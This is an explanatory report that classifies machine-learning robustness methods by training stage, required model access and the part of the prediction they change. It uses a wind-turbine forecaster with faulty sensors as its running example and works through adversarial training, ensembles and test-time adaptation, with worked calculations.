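# Classifying robustness methods by stage, model access and target, and deciding which can be compared fairly

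## Predictors, disturbed inputs and three questions about a robustness method

A machine-learning model that scores well in testing can do much worse in use because its inputs are damaged. A sensor loses its calibration, a data link fails, or somebody alters an image to mislead the model. Researchers have proposed many ways to limit the harm, including training on deliberately corrupted data, redesigning the model, reconstructing missing measurements, and averaging the outputs of several models. These techniques differ greatly in what they require of the people applying them. For instance, a firm that rents a finished model over the internet can average the model's outputs but cannot retrain it.

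In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) classify robustness techniques by the stage at which they act, the model access they require, and the part of the prediction process they change. The classification is useful because benchmarks put these techniques side by side in one table, and Windmann and colleagues argue that these differences "determine which comparisons are meaningful".

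### A turbine forecaster and its sensors

A forecaster of wind-turbine power might receive the last 96 hours of readings from the turbine's sensors and return the expected power for each of the next six hours. Windmann and colleagues' benchmark, SensorFault-Bench, includes a task of this form with 65 input channels. The forecaster is a predictor, meaning a trained model that maps an input to a forecast, a class or another output. In this report, *X* is the table of past readings, *f* is the predictor, *f(X)* is its forecast and *Y* is the power that the turbine goes on to produce.

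A disturbance is a change to *X* that leaves *Y* as it was. Three kinds matter for the turbine:

- A sensor drifts when its readings move away from the true value. Engineers usually mean an error that grows over time. SensorFault-Bench simplifies this to a constant offset across the whole 96 hours, of up to 0.75 standard deviations of the channel.
- A sensor sticks when it goes on repeating its last valid reading.
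- Sensors drop out when no readings arrive, for example during maintenance or a power cut. Live systems commonly fill such a gap with the last value before it, and the benchmark does the same on all channels at once.

A stuck sensor and a dropout therefore reach the forecaster in much the same form, as a flat line, but the dropout is easier for an operator to find. The data pipeline can detect and flag the gap, whereas a stuck sensor keeps delivering plausible numbers, and only a separate fault detector would catch it. Any method that repairs inputs has to know which inputs need repair.

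In all three cases the turbine itself runs as before. Ice on the blades, by contrast, would change the power produced as well as the readings. Windmann and colleagues leave such changes out of their test because scoring them could require knowing how much power the turbine would have produced in circumstances that never occurred.

The base model is the forecaster without any added protection. A robustness method is any change to its training, structure, inputs or outputs that is meant to keep it accurate when a disturbance occurs. Windmann and colleagues measure a method's effect by comparing the protected forecaster with its paired baseline, the base model of the same architecture on the same dataset. Without that pairing, a good score might come from the architecture rather than the method.

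### Natural faults and adversarial perturbations

Nobody chooses drift, sticking or dropout with the forecaster in mind, and they would occur in the same way if the operator replaced it with another model. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone chooses because it makes the predictor err. *Machine Learning Robustness* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2024) gives the example of noise, invisible to a human, that leads a model to label harmless moles as malignant tumours. Adversarial changes can also be visible, such as a pair of sunglasses used against a face detector. The two kinds of change can look alike. A white patch on a traffic sign may be snow, or a sticker that someone placed there after trying several positions.

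The two kinds of disturbance usually call for different scores. For natural faults, the evaluator fixes a list of scenarios in advance and measures the predictor's error under each. One option is to average over the list. Ben Braiek and Khomh cite an influential example from image classification, in which Hendrycks and Dietterich define robustness as average-case performance over a set of corruptions. An average over scenarios makes most sense when its weights reflect how often each fault occurs, and Windmann and colleagues have no estimate of that. They report the worst scenario instead, which needs no weights and keeps one severe failure from disappearing among several mild ones:

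$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\ell(f(X_p),Y)\right]$$

Here *p* runs over the fault scenarios, *X_p* is the input under fault *p*, *ℓ* is the error of one forecast, and 𝔼 is the average over the test data and the fault's severities.

For adversarial perturbations, the evaluator looks for the worst change to each input separately:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \ell(f(X+\delta),Y)\right]$$

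The set *Δ* limits how the adversary can change the input. For example, it might let each reading change by at most a tenth of a standard deviation. Without a limit, the adversary could replace the whole input, and the score would be uninformative.

The score depends on whether the maximum is taken outside or inside the average. Suppose that a fixed upward shift gives an error of 3 on windy days and 1 on calm days, that a downward shift does the reverse, and that windy and calm days are equally common. Each shift has an average error of 2, so the worst-scenario score is 2. An adversary who picks the direction afresh each day achieves 3. Over the same set of shifts, the adversarial score is never lower than the worst-scenario score. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) proves this inequality for a closely related problem. The adversarial score is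 often too pessimistic as an estimate of error under natural faults, because a drifting sensor's error does not change each day to whatever is most damaging. An average over natural faults, however, gives no assurance against an attacker.

The distinction applies to disturbances, not to methods. For example, adversarial training, which exposes a model during training to perturbations chosen to raise its error, is a well-known defence against attackers, but Windmann and colleagues also test it against sensor faults.

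### Clean error, fault-time error and degradation

Three numbers describe how well a predictor performs. Clean error is its error on undisturbed test inputs, and fault-time error is its error on disturbed ones. Degradation is fault-time error divided by clean error, so a value of 1 means the disturbance did not increase the error. For forecasts, the error is commonly the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome.

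If the turbine forecaster has a clean error of 0.30 and its error rises to 0.45 when a sensor drifts, its degradation is 0.45 / 0.30 = 1.5, which means the fault has increased the error by 50%. We now apply two imaginary robustness methods to this forecaster.

| Forecaster | Clean error | Fault-time error | Degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.30 | 0.45 | 1.50 |
| With method A | 0.40 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
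| With method B | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.67 |

Method B lowered the error in both conditions, while method A brought no improvement under the fault and made the forecaster worse on ordinary days. Judged by degradation alone, however, A is a success and B a failure. This is because degradation measures error under a fault relative to the predictor's own normal error, so a higher normal error makes the degradation look smaller. For example, a forecaster that ignores its sensors and always returns the turbine's average output is useless, but its degradation is exactly 1 because no sensor fault can affect it.

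Real models show a milder form of the same thing. On the wind-turbine task, Windmann and colleagues tested Chronos-2, a large pretrained forecaster used without further training, and PatchTST, a smaller model they trained on the turbine's data. At each model's worst fault, Chronos-2 had the lower degradation ratio, 1.160 against 1.202. But its clean error was higher, 0.401 against 0.354, and so its fault-time error was too, 0.466 against 0.426. Retraining PatchTST with two other random seeds left the order unchanged on all three measures. Chronos-2's clean error was also higher than the 0.389 scored by a rule that repeats the last power reading. An operator choosing between the two models for this turbine would have little reason to prefer Chronos-2, despite its lower degradation ratio.

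The ratio also depends on whether it is calculated from accuracy or error. Ben Braiek and Khomh describe a robustness score for classifiers that divides accuracy on perturbed data by accuracy on clean data, so a lower score is worse. A classifier whose accuracy falls from 90% to 72% scores 0.8, which sounds tolerable, but its error rate has risen from 10% to 28%, making it 2.8 times as high. Both ratios are correct, and a reader who sees either one without the underlying error rates can easily misjudge the loss.

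### Robust in what respect, and to what

Ben Braiek and Khomh use a definition from the philosophy of machine learning that is more exact than the everyday one, because it treats robustness as a relation between two things instead of a property of one. The robustness target is the quantity that should stay stable, and the modifier is the thing whose changes might upset it. A complete claim also states the range of changes considered and a tolerance, which is how much the target is allowed to move.

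For the turbine, the target could be forecast error and the modifier the readings of one wind-speed sensor. The range could be constant offsets of up to 0.75 standard deviations, and the tolerance a degradation of 1.2. The forecaster with a degradation of 1.5 fails that requirement, but it would pass if the operator could accept a doubling of the error. Neither result would show how the forecaster handles a dropout, which changes the readings in a different way. The right tolerance depends on the use. Ben Braiek and Khomh note that a model supporting clinical decisions has to meet a stricter tolerance than a spam filter.

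The target can vary as much as the modifier. Lakkaraju and colleagues want the explanation of a model's behaviour to stay valid when the data shift, and a shift could make the explanation wrong without reducing the model's accuracy. Even for a forecaster, stable forecasts and stable accuracy are separate aims, because an accurate forecaster has to change its forecast when the wind drops.

The forecaster that always returns the average output trivially satisfies this definition, since changes in the sensors do not affect it. Ben Braiek and Khomh therefore treat good performance on ordinary data as necessary but not sufficient for robustness. In the terms used above, clean error must be acceptable before degradation is worth discussing.

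### Three questions to ask of a method

Suppose that the operator finds the forecaster too sensitive to faulty sensors and looks for a remedy. Three questions narrow the choice.

*When does the method act?* Windmann and colleagues call a method ante-hoc if it acts before the predictor is final. For example, the developers could add artificial drift to the training data so that the finished forecaster depends less on any single channel being right. A post-hoc method acts after training. Randomized smoothing, for example, leaves the finished forecaster unchanged, runs it on many noisy copies of the same 96 hours and combines the forecasts.

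*How much access to the model does the method need?* Averaging the forecasts of several trained models is a black-box method because it requires only their outputs. Adversarial training is white-box because it finds harmful perturbations using the model's gradients, which give the rate at which the error changes as each reading changes. Windmann and colleagues add a grey-box class between these for methods that need control over training but no access to the model's internals. One such method replaces the squared error used in training with a loss that gives less weight to very large errors.

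*What does it change?* An input-level method changes the data the predictor receives. For example, a small auxiliary model could estimate a missing wind reading from the other channels and pass the estimate to the forecaster. A model-level method changes the predictor itself. Reversible instance normalization, for example, adds one step that rescales each stretch of history to a common mean and spread, and another that undoes the rescaling on the forecast. An output-level method acts on the forecast. It might discard a forecast whose uncertainty is too high and hand the decision to a human operator.

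All three questions apply to every method. Adversarial training acts during training, needs gradients and changes the model. Randomized smoothing acts after training, needs only queries and works on the predictions. The answer to one question does not always determine the others. For example, developers can repair missing readings in the data before training, or an operator can add the repair years later to a forecaster that someone else supplied.

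### Where the scheme comes from

The three-part scheme appears in an appendix to the SensorFault-Bench paper, published in May 2026. Windmann and colleagues review several earlier classifications of robustness work. Some follow the phases of the machine-learning pipeline, while one on resilient systems separates sources of threat from activities such as absorbing a disturbance and recovering from it. They found that these classifications left open practical questions about comparing methods on a shared test, such as whether a method requires retraining and whether it depends on a particular architecture.

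They took their vocabulary from explainable AI, which builds tools to show why a model produced a given output. Surveys in that field already distinguished ante-hoc from post-hoc explanation, and model-specific tools from model-agnostic ones, which work with any model. The terms were common well before 2026. In 2020, Lakkaraju and colleagues described post hoc explanation techniques as differing in their access to the model, contrasting "black box" with "access to internals".

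The borrowing has limits, and Windmann and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of method have different objectives. A post-hoc explanation describes a prediction without changing it, whereas a post-hoc robustness method is meant to change the prediction that the user receives. Windmann and colleagues also decline to adopt the distinction between local and global scope from explainability research. In their view, whether stability holds around one forecast window or across all possible inputs is a property of the robustness claim and its test, not of how the method intervenes.

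Lakkaraju and colleagues propose an explanation technique that uses adversarial training to fit a simpler, readable model that imitates a finished black box. The technique is post hoc with respect to the black box, but it is a training procedure for the readable model. Robustness methods that add a second trained component raise the same difficulty, so a full description of their stage or access has to specify which model is meant.

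## Stage: whether the method acts before or after the predictor is trained

Windmann and colleagues define ante-hoc methods as those applied during "preprocessing, model design, or training before deployment", and post-hoc methods as those applied after the base predictor is trained. Of the seven methods in their benchmark, five are ante-hoc and two, ensembles and randomized smoothing, are post-hoc.

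### Deployment or the end of training

These definitions rely on two different events, deployment and the end of training, which can be months apart. Suppose the turbine's developers finish training the forecaster in March, spend April fitting a small model that reconstructs missing wind readings, and deploy both in May. The repair model is both ante-hoc and post-hoc, because it is preprocessing that existed before deployment but was added after the forecaster was trained.

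In their survey of methods outside their benchmark, Windmann and colleagues use a third wording, in which ante-hoc input methods act before the fitted predictor "is fixed". They classify imputation, which fills in missing values, as ante-hoc. They classify a wrapper as post-hoc if it lets an existing forecaster run on only some of its variables. But developers can add imputation before or after the predictor is fixed, so knowing that a method is imputation isn't enough to determine its stage.

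The end of the base model's training is a better working boundary than deployment because it happens once, whereas a model may be deployed many times, or never if it exists only for a benchmark. Which side of this boundary a method falls on also affects how precisely an evaluator can measure its effect. A post-hoc method can use exactly the same weights as its paired baseline, so the difference in error comes from the method. An ante-hoc method needs its own training run, and two runs differ partly by chance. When Windmann and colleagues repeated their search and training with three random seeds, worst-scenario degradation varied by up to 0.118 in 18 of 20 combinations of architecture and dataset, and by more in the other two. Adversarial training lowered degradation on the turbine task with all three seeds, by 0.059 on average, but a single pair of runs would have been weak evidence of that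 effect.

The choice has two drawbacks. Stage depends on how a system was built, which a buyer cannot always tell from the finished product. The post-hoc class is also very broad, since it includes both a one-line filter and a repair network that takes days to train.

The boundary also differs from usage in some fields. In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) divide techniques for detecting unfamiliar inputs into post-hoc and training-based. They describe the training-based ones as involving "a post-training step with a modified loss function", which would be post-hoc under this report's definition.

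### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is clearly ante-hoc because it replaces the objective that the predictor learns from. Ordinary training looks for weights *θ* that give a low average error on the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, instead minimise the adversarial score, which assumes the worst permitted change to each input:

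$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \ell(f_\theta(X+\delta),Y)\right]$$

No formula gives the inner maximum for a neural network, so the procedure searches for it with projected gradient descent. The search starts at a random point within the permitted set and repeats one step:

$$X^{t+1} = \Pi_{X+\Delta}\left(X^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_{X}\,\ell(f_\theta(X^{t}),Y)\right)\right)$$

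Each inner step uses the sign of the gradient ∇ to move every reading by a small amount *α* in the direction that raises the error. The projection *Π* then brings any reading that has passed the limit back within it. After a fixed number of inner steps, the outer step updates the weights as in ordinary training, but on the perturbed input.

For example, a toy forecaster predicts a turbine's output by multiplying one wind reading by a weight of 2. The reading is 1.0 and the turbine then produces 1.8, so the squared error is 0.04. The adversary can change the reading by at most 0.1, in steps of 0.05, and for simplicity starts from the true value. The first step raises the reading to 1.05 and the squared error to 0.09, and the second raises them to 1.10 and 0.16. A third step would reach 1.15, so the projection returns the reading to 1.10. With a learning rate of 0.1, the outer step then lowers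 the weight to 1.912, whereas ordinary training on the true reading would have lowered it only to 1.96.

The most harmful change depends on the current weights, so the method has to search for it again on every batch. Mądry and colleagues used 7 inner steps on CIFAR10, a set of small photographs, and 40 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Each inner step takes roughly as much computation as an ordinary weight update, so a training step takes about 8 times the usual computation on CIFAR10 and 41 times on MNIST. The finished predictor still runs at its normal speed.

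Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered images. On CIFAR10, Mądry and colleagues report 95.2% accuracy on these images for a normally trained network and 87.3% for an adversarially trained one, which scored 45.8% under a 20-step attack. Adversarial training failed on very small networks, which gave every image the same label, although ordinary training had worked for them. A developer who wants this protection may therefore need a larger model from the start.

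If a developer runs the same loop for a few extra rounds on a fully trained forecaster, the procedure is post-hoc with respect to that forecaster rather than ante-hoc.

### Predictors that adapt during use

Test-time adaptation changes a deployed predictor using the inputs it receives. Because learning continues after deployment, it is less obvious when training ended.

An influential example is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for classifiers. Imagine an image classifier that learned from clear photographs and now receives foggy ones, with nobody available to label them. Tent uses the classifier's own uncertainty as a substitute for labels. It measures this by entropy, where *p_c* is the probability that the classifier gives to class *c*:

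$$H = -\sum_{c} p_c \log p_c$$

A prediction with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has an entropy of 1.03, while one with 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39. Wang and colleagues found that low-entropy predictions were more often correct and that heavier corruption raised entropy, so they adjust the network to lower it.

Tent updates less than 1% of a network's parameters and leaves the rest fixed. The parameters it updates are in the normalization layers that many networks contain. These layers bring internal signals to a standard mean and spread, then apply a learned scale and shift. Tent replaces the means and spreads from training with estimates from the current batch of test images. After the network makes its predictions, Tent moves the scales and shifts one gradient step towards lower entropy, which affects the next batch. Tent adapts on batches because it could trivially minimize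 entropy on a single image by giving all the probability to the class that is already most likely.

Tent changes a model's weights but is still post-hoc, because it starts with a finished model and needs neither the original data nor any change to the original training. Test-time training, an older technique, does change the original training. As Wang and colleagues describe it, developers first train the network on its main task and an auxiliary one together, such as recognising how far an image has been rotated. The network can then keep learning the auxiliary task after deployment, where no labels exist for the main one. Someone with only an ordinary finished model cannot add this method, so it makes sense to classify it by its earliest requirement, as ante-hoc.

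Tent cannot be applied directly to forecasting, because a forecast of 1.3 megawatts has no class probabilities. *Test-Time Adaptation for Non-stationary Time Series* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) instead minimises the variance among forecasts for slightly altered copies of the same history. A forecaster could reach zero variance by returning the same wrong number for every copy, so the updates have to be limited. In the paper's tests, the method improved forecasts under gradual synthetic drift. On financial data, refreshing the normalization statistics was more reliable, and more aggressive updates sometimes did harm. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes a similar problem with entropy minimisation, where errors can accumulate as the model learns from its own predictions.

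Forecasters have an advantage over image classifiers here because the right answer usually arrives soon after the prediction. *Battling the Non-stationarity in Time Series Forecasting via Test-time Adaptation* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes TAFAS, a method that uses these answers. If the turbine forecaster predicts the next six hours at noon, two of its six values can be checked by two o'clock. TAFAS learns from partly observed outcomes like this as well as from complete ones, as *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains. It leaves the original forecaster unchanged and trains small calibration modules around it. *COSA* (Im and Kwon, 2026) instead uses a single adapter that corrects the forecast itself. *DBCM* (October 2026) reports an average error reduction of 6.2%, against 4.1% for TAFAS.

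All of these methods are post-hoc, but they were designed for changing conditions, and gains there may not carry over to faulty sensors. If the turbine's power meter drifts, so do the outcomes TAFAS learns from, and its calibration modules could learn to predict the meter's faulty readings instead of the actual power.

### Robustness added to a finished model

Adversarial training needs training data, but *PETER* (Ciotinga, Dai and Choi, 2026) shows that, for one family of models, a similar min-max procedure can work on a trained model without any data.

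PETER works on probabilistic circuits, which are networks of sums and products that represent a probability distribution. A user can calculate many quantities exactly from a circuit and draw artificial samples from it. PETER makes two copies of the trained circuit, one to protect and one to act as an adversary. It draws samples from the adversary and adjusts the protected copy to give them a higher probability. Then it adjusts the adversary so that its samples become less probable under the protected copy. PETER alternates these two adjustments until they settle. A penalty keeps the adversary within a set distance of the original circuit, measured by a version of the Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another.

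Ciotinga and colleagues tested PETER on seven datasets at three levels of corruption. They compared it with the original circuits and with an earlier robust method that trains circuits from scratch on the data. They scored each by log-likelihood, where values closer to zero are better. On the NLTCS dataset, with one altered entry per record, PETER scored −9.31 when an adversary chose the alterations, against −10.91 for the earlier method and −11.26 for the original circuit. On clean data, PETER scored −6.79, slightly worse than the original's −6.09 but much better than the earlier method's −9.36.

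PETER beat the earlier method in 19 of 21 comparisons on clean data. On adversarial data, PETER is described in the paper's summary as ahead on most of the datasets, but the published scores put it ahead in 10 of 21 comparisons, six of them at the lowest level of corruption. The adversary also chose its alterations to harm the original circuit, not the version that PETER had protected.

PETER is post-hoc by any of the definitions above, although it changes every part of the model and uses much the same mathematics as adversarial training. An operator could not apply it to the turbine forecaster, because a typical neural forecaster predicts power from sensor readings without representing the distribution of those readings. The operator would therefore have nothing to sample from in place of the missing data.

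### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the predictions of several models. The members might share an architecture and differ only in their random seeds, or they might learn from different samples of the data. If three forecasters predict 1.2, 1.3 and 2.6 megawatts, their mean is 1.7 and their median is 1.3, so the median is less affected by one member's large error. Windmann and colleagues found ensembles to be the most consistent way of reducing error in their benchmark. On the turbine task, ensembles lowered clean error by 0.007 and worst-scenario fault-time error by 0.016, averaged over five architectures.

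Windmann and colleagues class ensembles as post-hoc because the members are complete before anyone combines them. This is right about timing but can mislead readers about how much computation an ensemble needs. An operator who has one forecaster and wants an ensemble of eight has to train seven more, which takes about as much computation as adversarial training with seven inner steps, and then has to run all eight for every forecast. If the eight forecasters already exist, the operator can combine them in an afternoon without any training.

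### Models that someone else pretrained

A foundation model such as Chronos-2 is pretrained extensively before its user starts working with it. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2026) defines post-training as any procedure that comes after this pretraining and improves the model for a particular use. The definition covers combining several models and correcting outputs, but also fine-tuning, which continues training on the user's own data.

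If the turbine operator fine-tunes a foundation model with adversarial perturbations, the method is post-hoc relative to pretraining. But if the operator was going to fine-tune the model anyway, the perturbations are part of the training that produces the turbine forecaster, so the method is ante-hoc.

The choice of paired baseline can determine which reading applies. If the evaluator compares the result with the foundation model as supplied, that model is the base and all the fine-tuning came afterwards. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the perturbations from the benefit of seeing turbine data. If the evaluator instead compares the result with an ordinarily fine-tuned copy, the method is ante-hoc and the two effects can be separated. Windmann and colleagues did not face this question because they applied robustness methods only to models they had trained themselves and tested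 Chronos-2 without any.

### Static and adaptive methods

Some post-hoc methods keep changing once they are in use. *Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) separates static defences, which stay the same for all inputs, from adaptive ones, which adjust the model or the input to the test data before each prediction. PETER and a fixed ensemble are static, while Tent and TAFAS are adaptive. Test-time training is also adaptive, although its preparation is ante-hoc.

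Some methods that Singh and colleagues call adaptive carry nothing over from one input to the next. One kind cleans each image by solving a small optimisation problem for that image alone. This delays every prediction, but earlier inputs don't affect later predictions. Tent carries changes forward, so its predictions can depend on the order in which inputs arrive.

Singh and colleagues propose a static technique. It passes the training data through an already trained classifier, identifies the directions in the classifier's last internal representation that are most useful and hardest to disturb, and edits the final layer's weights so that it uses only those directions. The edited model has the same size and speed as the original.

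Stage is also separate from a component's position in the data pipeline. The turbine's repair model processes the readings before the forecaster does, even though the developers added it last.

### What stage means for the people applying a method

Stage settles one practical matter fairly directly. An ante-hoc method requires someone with the right and the means to train the predictor, so a customer who rents a finished model has to ask the supplier for it. Other costs vary a good deal within the post-hoc class:

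| Method | Stage | Data needed | Extra training | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, 7 inner steps | Ante-hoc | Labelled training data | About 7 ordinary runs | None |
| Ensemble of eight | Post-hoc | Training data for any missing members | Up to 7 ordinary runs | 7 more model runs |
| Robust Feature Inference | Post-hoc | Training data | One pass over the data and a weight edit | None |
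| PETER | Post-hoc | None | A separate min-max optimisation | None |
| Tent | Post-hoc | Unlabelled inputs met in use | None beforehand | About one gradient per input |
| TAFAS | Post-hoc | Inputs and outcomes met in use | None for the forecaster itself | Running and updating the calibration modules |

Training data can be the hardest thing to obtain. Wang and colleagues note that a supplier may withhold it because of privacy, profit or bandwidth. Robust Feature Inference needs this data, so most customers cannot use it even though it is post-hoc. They can still use Tent if they can update the model's parameters.

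How much delay is acceptable depends on the application. According to Singh and colleagues, adaptive defences take 2 to 500 times as long per prediction as the underlying model. If the turbine forecaster needs 20 milliseconds, a 500-fold increase means a ten-second wait, which hardly matters for an hourly forecast but would be unacceptable in a car's camera system.

Methods that carry changes forward also complicate testing, because the operator approves one version of the predictor and later relies on another. Windmann and colleagues kept all weights fixed during their evaluation, so they excluded TAFAS. They would include such methods if the developers commit to an adaptation procedure before scoring begins.

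## Access: what the method needs from the model

Tent and randomized smoothing are both post-hoc, but a customer who rents an image classifier over the internet can use only randomized smoothing. The service returns only predictions, and Tent has to adjust the classifier's parameters. Researchers largely agree on what "black-box" and "white-box" mean, but they use "grey-box" for quite different things.

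### Two meanings of grey-box

Windmann and colleagues wrote their definitions for people who build and compare forecasters. *Adapting in the Dark* (Zhang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) instead defines its terms for people who want to adapt someone else's finished model. It proposes BETA, a method for improving an image classifier that the user can reach only through an online service.

| Class | Windmann and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
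|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The method queries a trained predictor and wraps its inputs or outputs | The user sends raw inputs and receives output probabilities |
| Grey-box | The method changes training, or combines models, in ways that carry over to other models | The user can also read internal features, but much of the model stays hidden |
| White-box | The method uses the current model's gradients, hidden states or architecture-specific parts | The user has the full architecture and all the weights |

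The two schemes put a method called T3A in different categories. Most of a neural classifier turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a final layer turns the features into class scores. T3A uses the features of incoming unlabelled images to work out typical features for each class, then assigns each new image to the class whose typical features are nearest to its own. Zhang and colleagues' scheme makes T3A grey-box because it reads features but needs no gradients. Under Windmann and colleagues' definitions, any use of hidden states, such as these features, makes a method white-box, so T3A is in the same category as adversarial training.

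The boundary between white-box and grey-box methods can shift even within one paper. Zhang and colleagues list T3A as white-box in their main text and as grey-box in their appendix. An earlier survey, *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), uses only two classes, based on access to the model's parameters. This is simpler, but it puts a service that returns internal features in the same class as one that returns only answers.

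### Why retraining can be grey-box

Fault augmentation, one of the methods in SensorFault-Bench, adds artificial sensor faults to the training data. Windmann and colleagues class it as grey-box, although whoever applies it must be able to overwrite every weight in the forecaster, which seems like the fullest access possible.

Access describes how much information a method needs about the inside of the model. Fault augmentation changes the data and passes them to the ordinary training routine. That routine uses gradients to update the weights, but the augmentation code never handles the gradients and works equally well for a recurrent network or a transformer. Adversarial training, by contrast, needs the current model's gradients to produce its training data.

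Suppose a supplier will retrain its forecaster on data that customers upload, but won't release the weights. A customer could then use fault augmentation, but not adversarial training. Retraining with augmented data would still count as white-box in Zhang and colleagues' scheme, because someone who can only send inputs or read features cannot retrain the model.

Windmann and colleagues' definition also produces a borderline case, because it excludes only adversarial gradients "of the current model" from the grey-box class. Training on harmful perturbations computed with a different model therefore counts as grey-box under this wording, even though the training data may look much the same as in ordinary adversarial training.

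### Seeing, changing and depending on an architecture

"Access" covers three independent requirements: what the user must be able to see, what they must be able to change, and whether the method works only with certain architectures.

*Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation* (Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) proposes LAME, which reads a classifier's features but changes only its outputs. The customer of the retraining service, by contrast, can change weights without seeing them.

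| Method | Must see | Must change | Works with |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAME | Probabilities and features | Nothing in the model | Any classifier that exposes features |
| T3A | Features | The final classification step | Any classifier that exposes features |
| Tent | Gradients | Normalization parameters | Networks with suitable normalization layers |
| Fault augmentation | Nothing inside the model | Weights, through ordinary training | Any trainable forecaster |
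| Adversarial training | Gradients with respect to the input | Weights | Any differentiable forecaster |

Needing more access does not make a method less portable across architectures. Windmann and colleagues applied adversarial training, a white-box method, to all five of the architectures they trained. They applied reversible instance normalization, a grey-box method, to only four, leaving out PatchTST because it already normalizes each stretch of history in a similar way. Portability also varies within Zhang and colleagues' grey-box class, which includes both T3A, which works with many architectures, and FOA, which works only with vision transformers because it relies on their internal tokens.

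A supplier asked for "grey-box access" therefore cannot know what to provide. A request for the last layer's features, or for permission to replace the training loss, would be clear.

### From labels to weights

For a classifier, the kinds of access run roughly from least to most:

- With labels only, the user learns that the image shows a dog. The user can still query several altered copies of the image and take a majority vote.
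- With probabilities, the user can also average predictions, measure their entropy and set aside uncertain cases.
- Features allow the user to find images that the classifier represents in similar ways, as T3A and LAME do.
- Gradients show how the output responds to each pixel, so the user can search efficiently for a helpful or harmful change to the image.
- With the weights, the user can compute everything above and also edit the model.
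- With the training data as well, the user can train the model again from the beginning.

Zhang and colleagues add a level between probabilities and features. Logits are the raw scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. Commercial services often withhold them to make the model harder to copy, so Zhang and colleagues class methods that need logits as grey-box. Their example is temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant *τ* and so makes the probabilities more or less extreme. But a user can get exactly the same result from the probabilities *p_k* alone:

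$$\frac{p_k^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Halving the logits gives 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. Taking the square root of each original probability and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the same three numbers. Withholding logits therefore affects temperature scaling only if the service also rounds its probabilities heavily or returns just the few largest.

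Training data fit awkwardly at the end of the list, because having the weights does not imply having the data. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) assumes that whoever adapts a deployed model has its weights but none of its training data, although it notes that some methods use a small amount. Conversely, an image-cleaning method discussed below needs the original training data but only query access to the classifier.

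The turbine forecaster has no classes, so its list would begin with the forecast itself. The later levels would be the same.

### The method's access and the attacker's access

Security researchers use "black-box" and "white-box" for what an adversary knows. This is separate from what the robustness method needs, and all four combinations occur:

| | The attacker can only send queries or practise on another model | The attacker has the weights and can compute gradients |
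|---|---|---|
| Black-box method | An operator averages a rented forecaster's answers over noisy inputs, and the attacker designs false readings on a forecaster of their own | An operator puts the same wrapper around a publicly released forecaster, and the attacker downloads the weights |
| White-box method | Developers adversarially train a classifier and keep it private, and the attacker tries out images through its public interface | Mądry and colleagues attack their own adversarially trained classifier, using its gradients |

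The attacker's access can change without changing the access a method needs. If someone leaks the private classifier's weights, the attacker has much more access, but adversarial training needs the same access as before. Windmann and colleagues cite work on solar forecasting that tests attacks under both kinds of attacker access. They treat such attacks as part of defining the threat and classify robustness methods separately.

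An attacker who knows about the wrapper as well as the weights can design an attack to get past the wrapper. Ordinary sensor faults involve no attacker, so only the method's access matters.

### LAME and the features it reads

LAME assumes that images with similar features probably belong to the same class. It takes a batch of images and adjusts each prediction towards those of its neighbours, while a penalty keeps the result close to the classifier's original answer. Boudiaf and colleagues repeat this update until the predictions settle:

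$$z_{ik} \leftarrow \frac{q_{ik}\,\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij} z_{jk}\right)}{\sum_{m} q_{im}\,\exp\left(\sum_j w_{ij} z_{jm}\right)}$$

Here *q_ik* is the classifier's original probability that image *i* belongs to class *k*, *z_ik* is the corrected probability, and *w_ij* measures how similar the features of images *i* and *j* are. Suppose the classifier gives an image a probability of 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for dog. The image has two close neighbours, each with a weight of 1 and a probability of 0.9 for cat. One update multiplies the cat probability by exp(1.8), or 6.05, and the dog probability by exp(0.2), or 1.22. After rescaling, cat has a probability of 0.80.

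LAME is useful for video, where neighbouring frames usually show the same object. In tests on streams of related images, it raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points on average. On shuffled images with balanced classes, it gave no noticeable benefit and at worst lowered accuracy by about half a point.

Zhang and colleagues class LAME as black-box because it needs neither parameters nor gradients. But the similarity *w_ij* is computed from the classifier's own features, so the published method is grey-box by their definition. A customer could make it black-box by measuring similarity with a separate local model, but this version might perform differently.

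### Learning a prompt from queries

A user who cannot change the classifier can add a visual prompt, a pattern of pixel changes *δ*, to every image. The user adjusts this pattern until the classifier performs better under the new conditions. Zhang and colleagues use a 16-pixel-wide frame around the edge of the image, with 39,936 adjustable values.

With gradients, a single backward pass would show how each of these values affects the output. Zeroth-order optimisation estimates the gradient from queries instead. One version, SPSA, shifts the whole prompt slightly in a random direction *Δ* and then in the opposite direction:

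$$\hat{g} = \frac{H(\delta+\mu\Delta)-H(\delta-\mu\Delta)}{2\mu}\,\Delta$$

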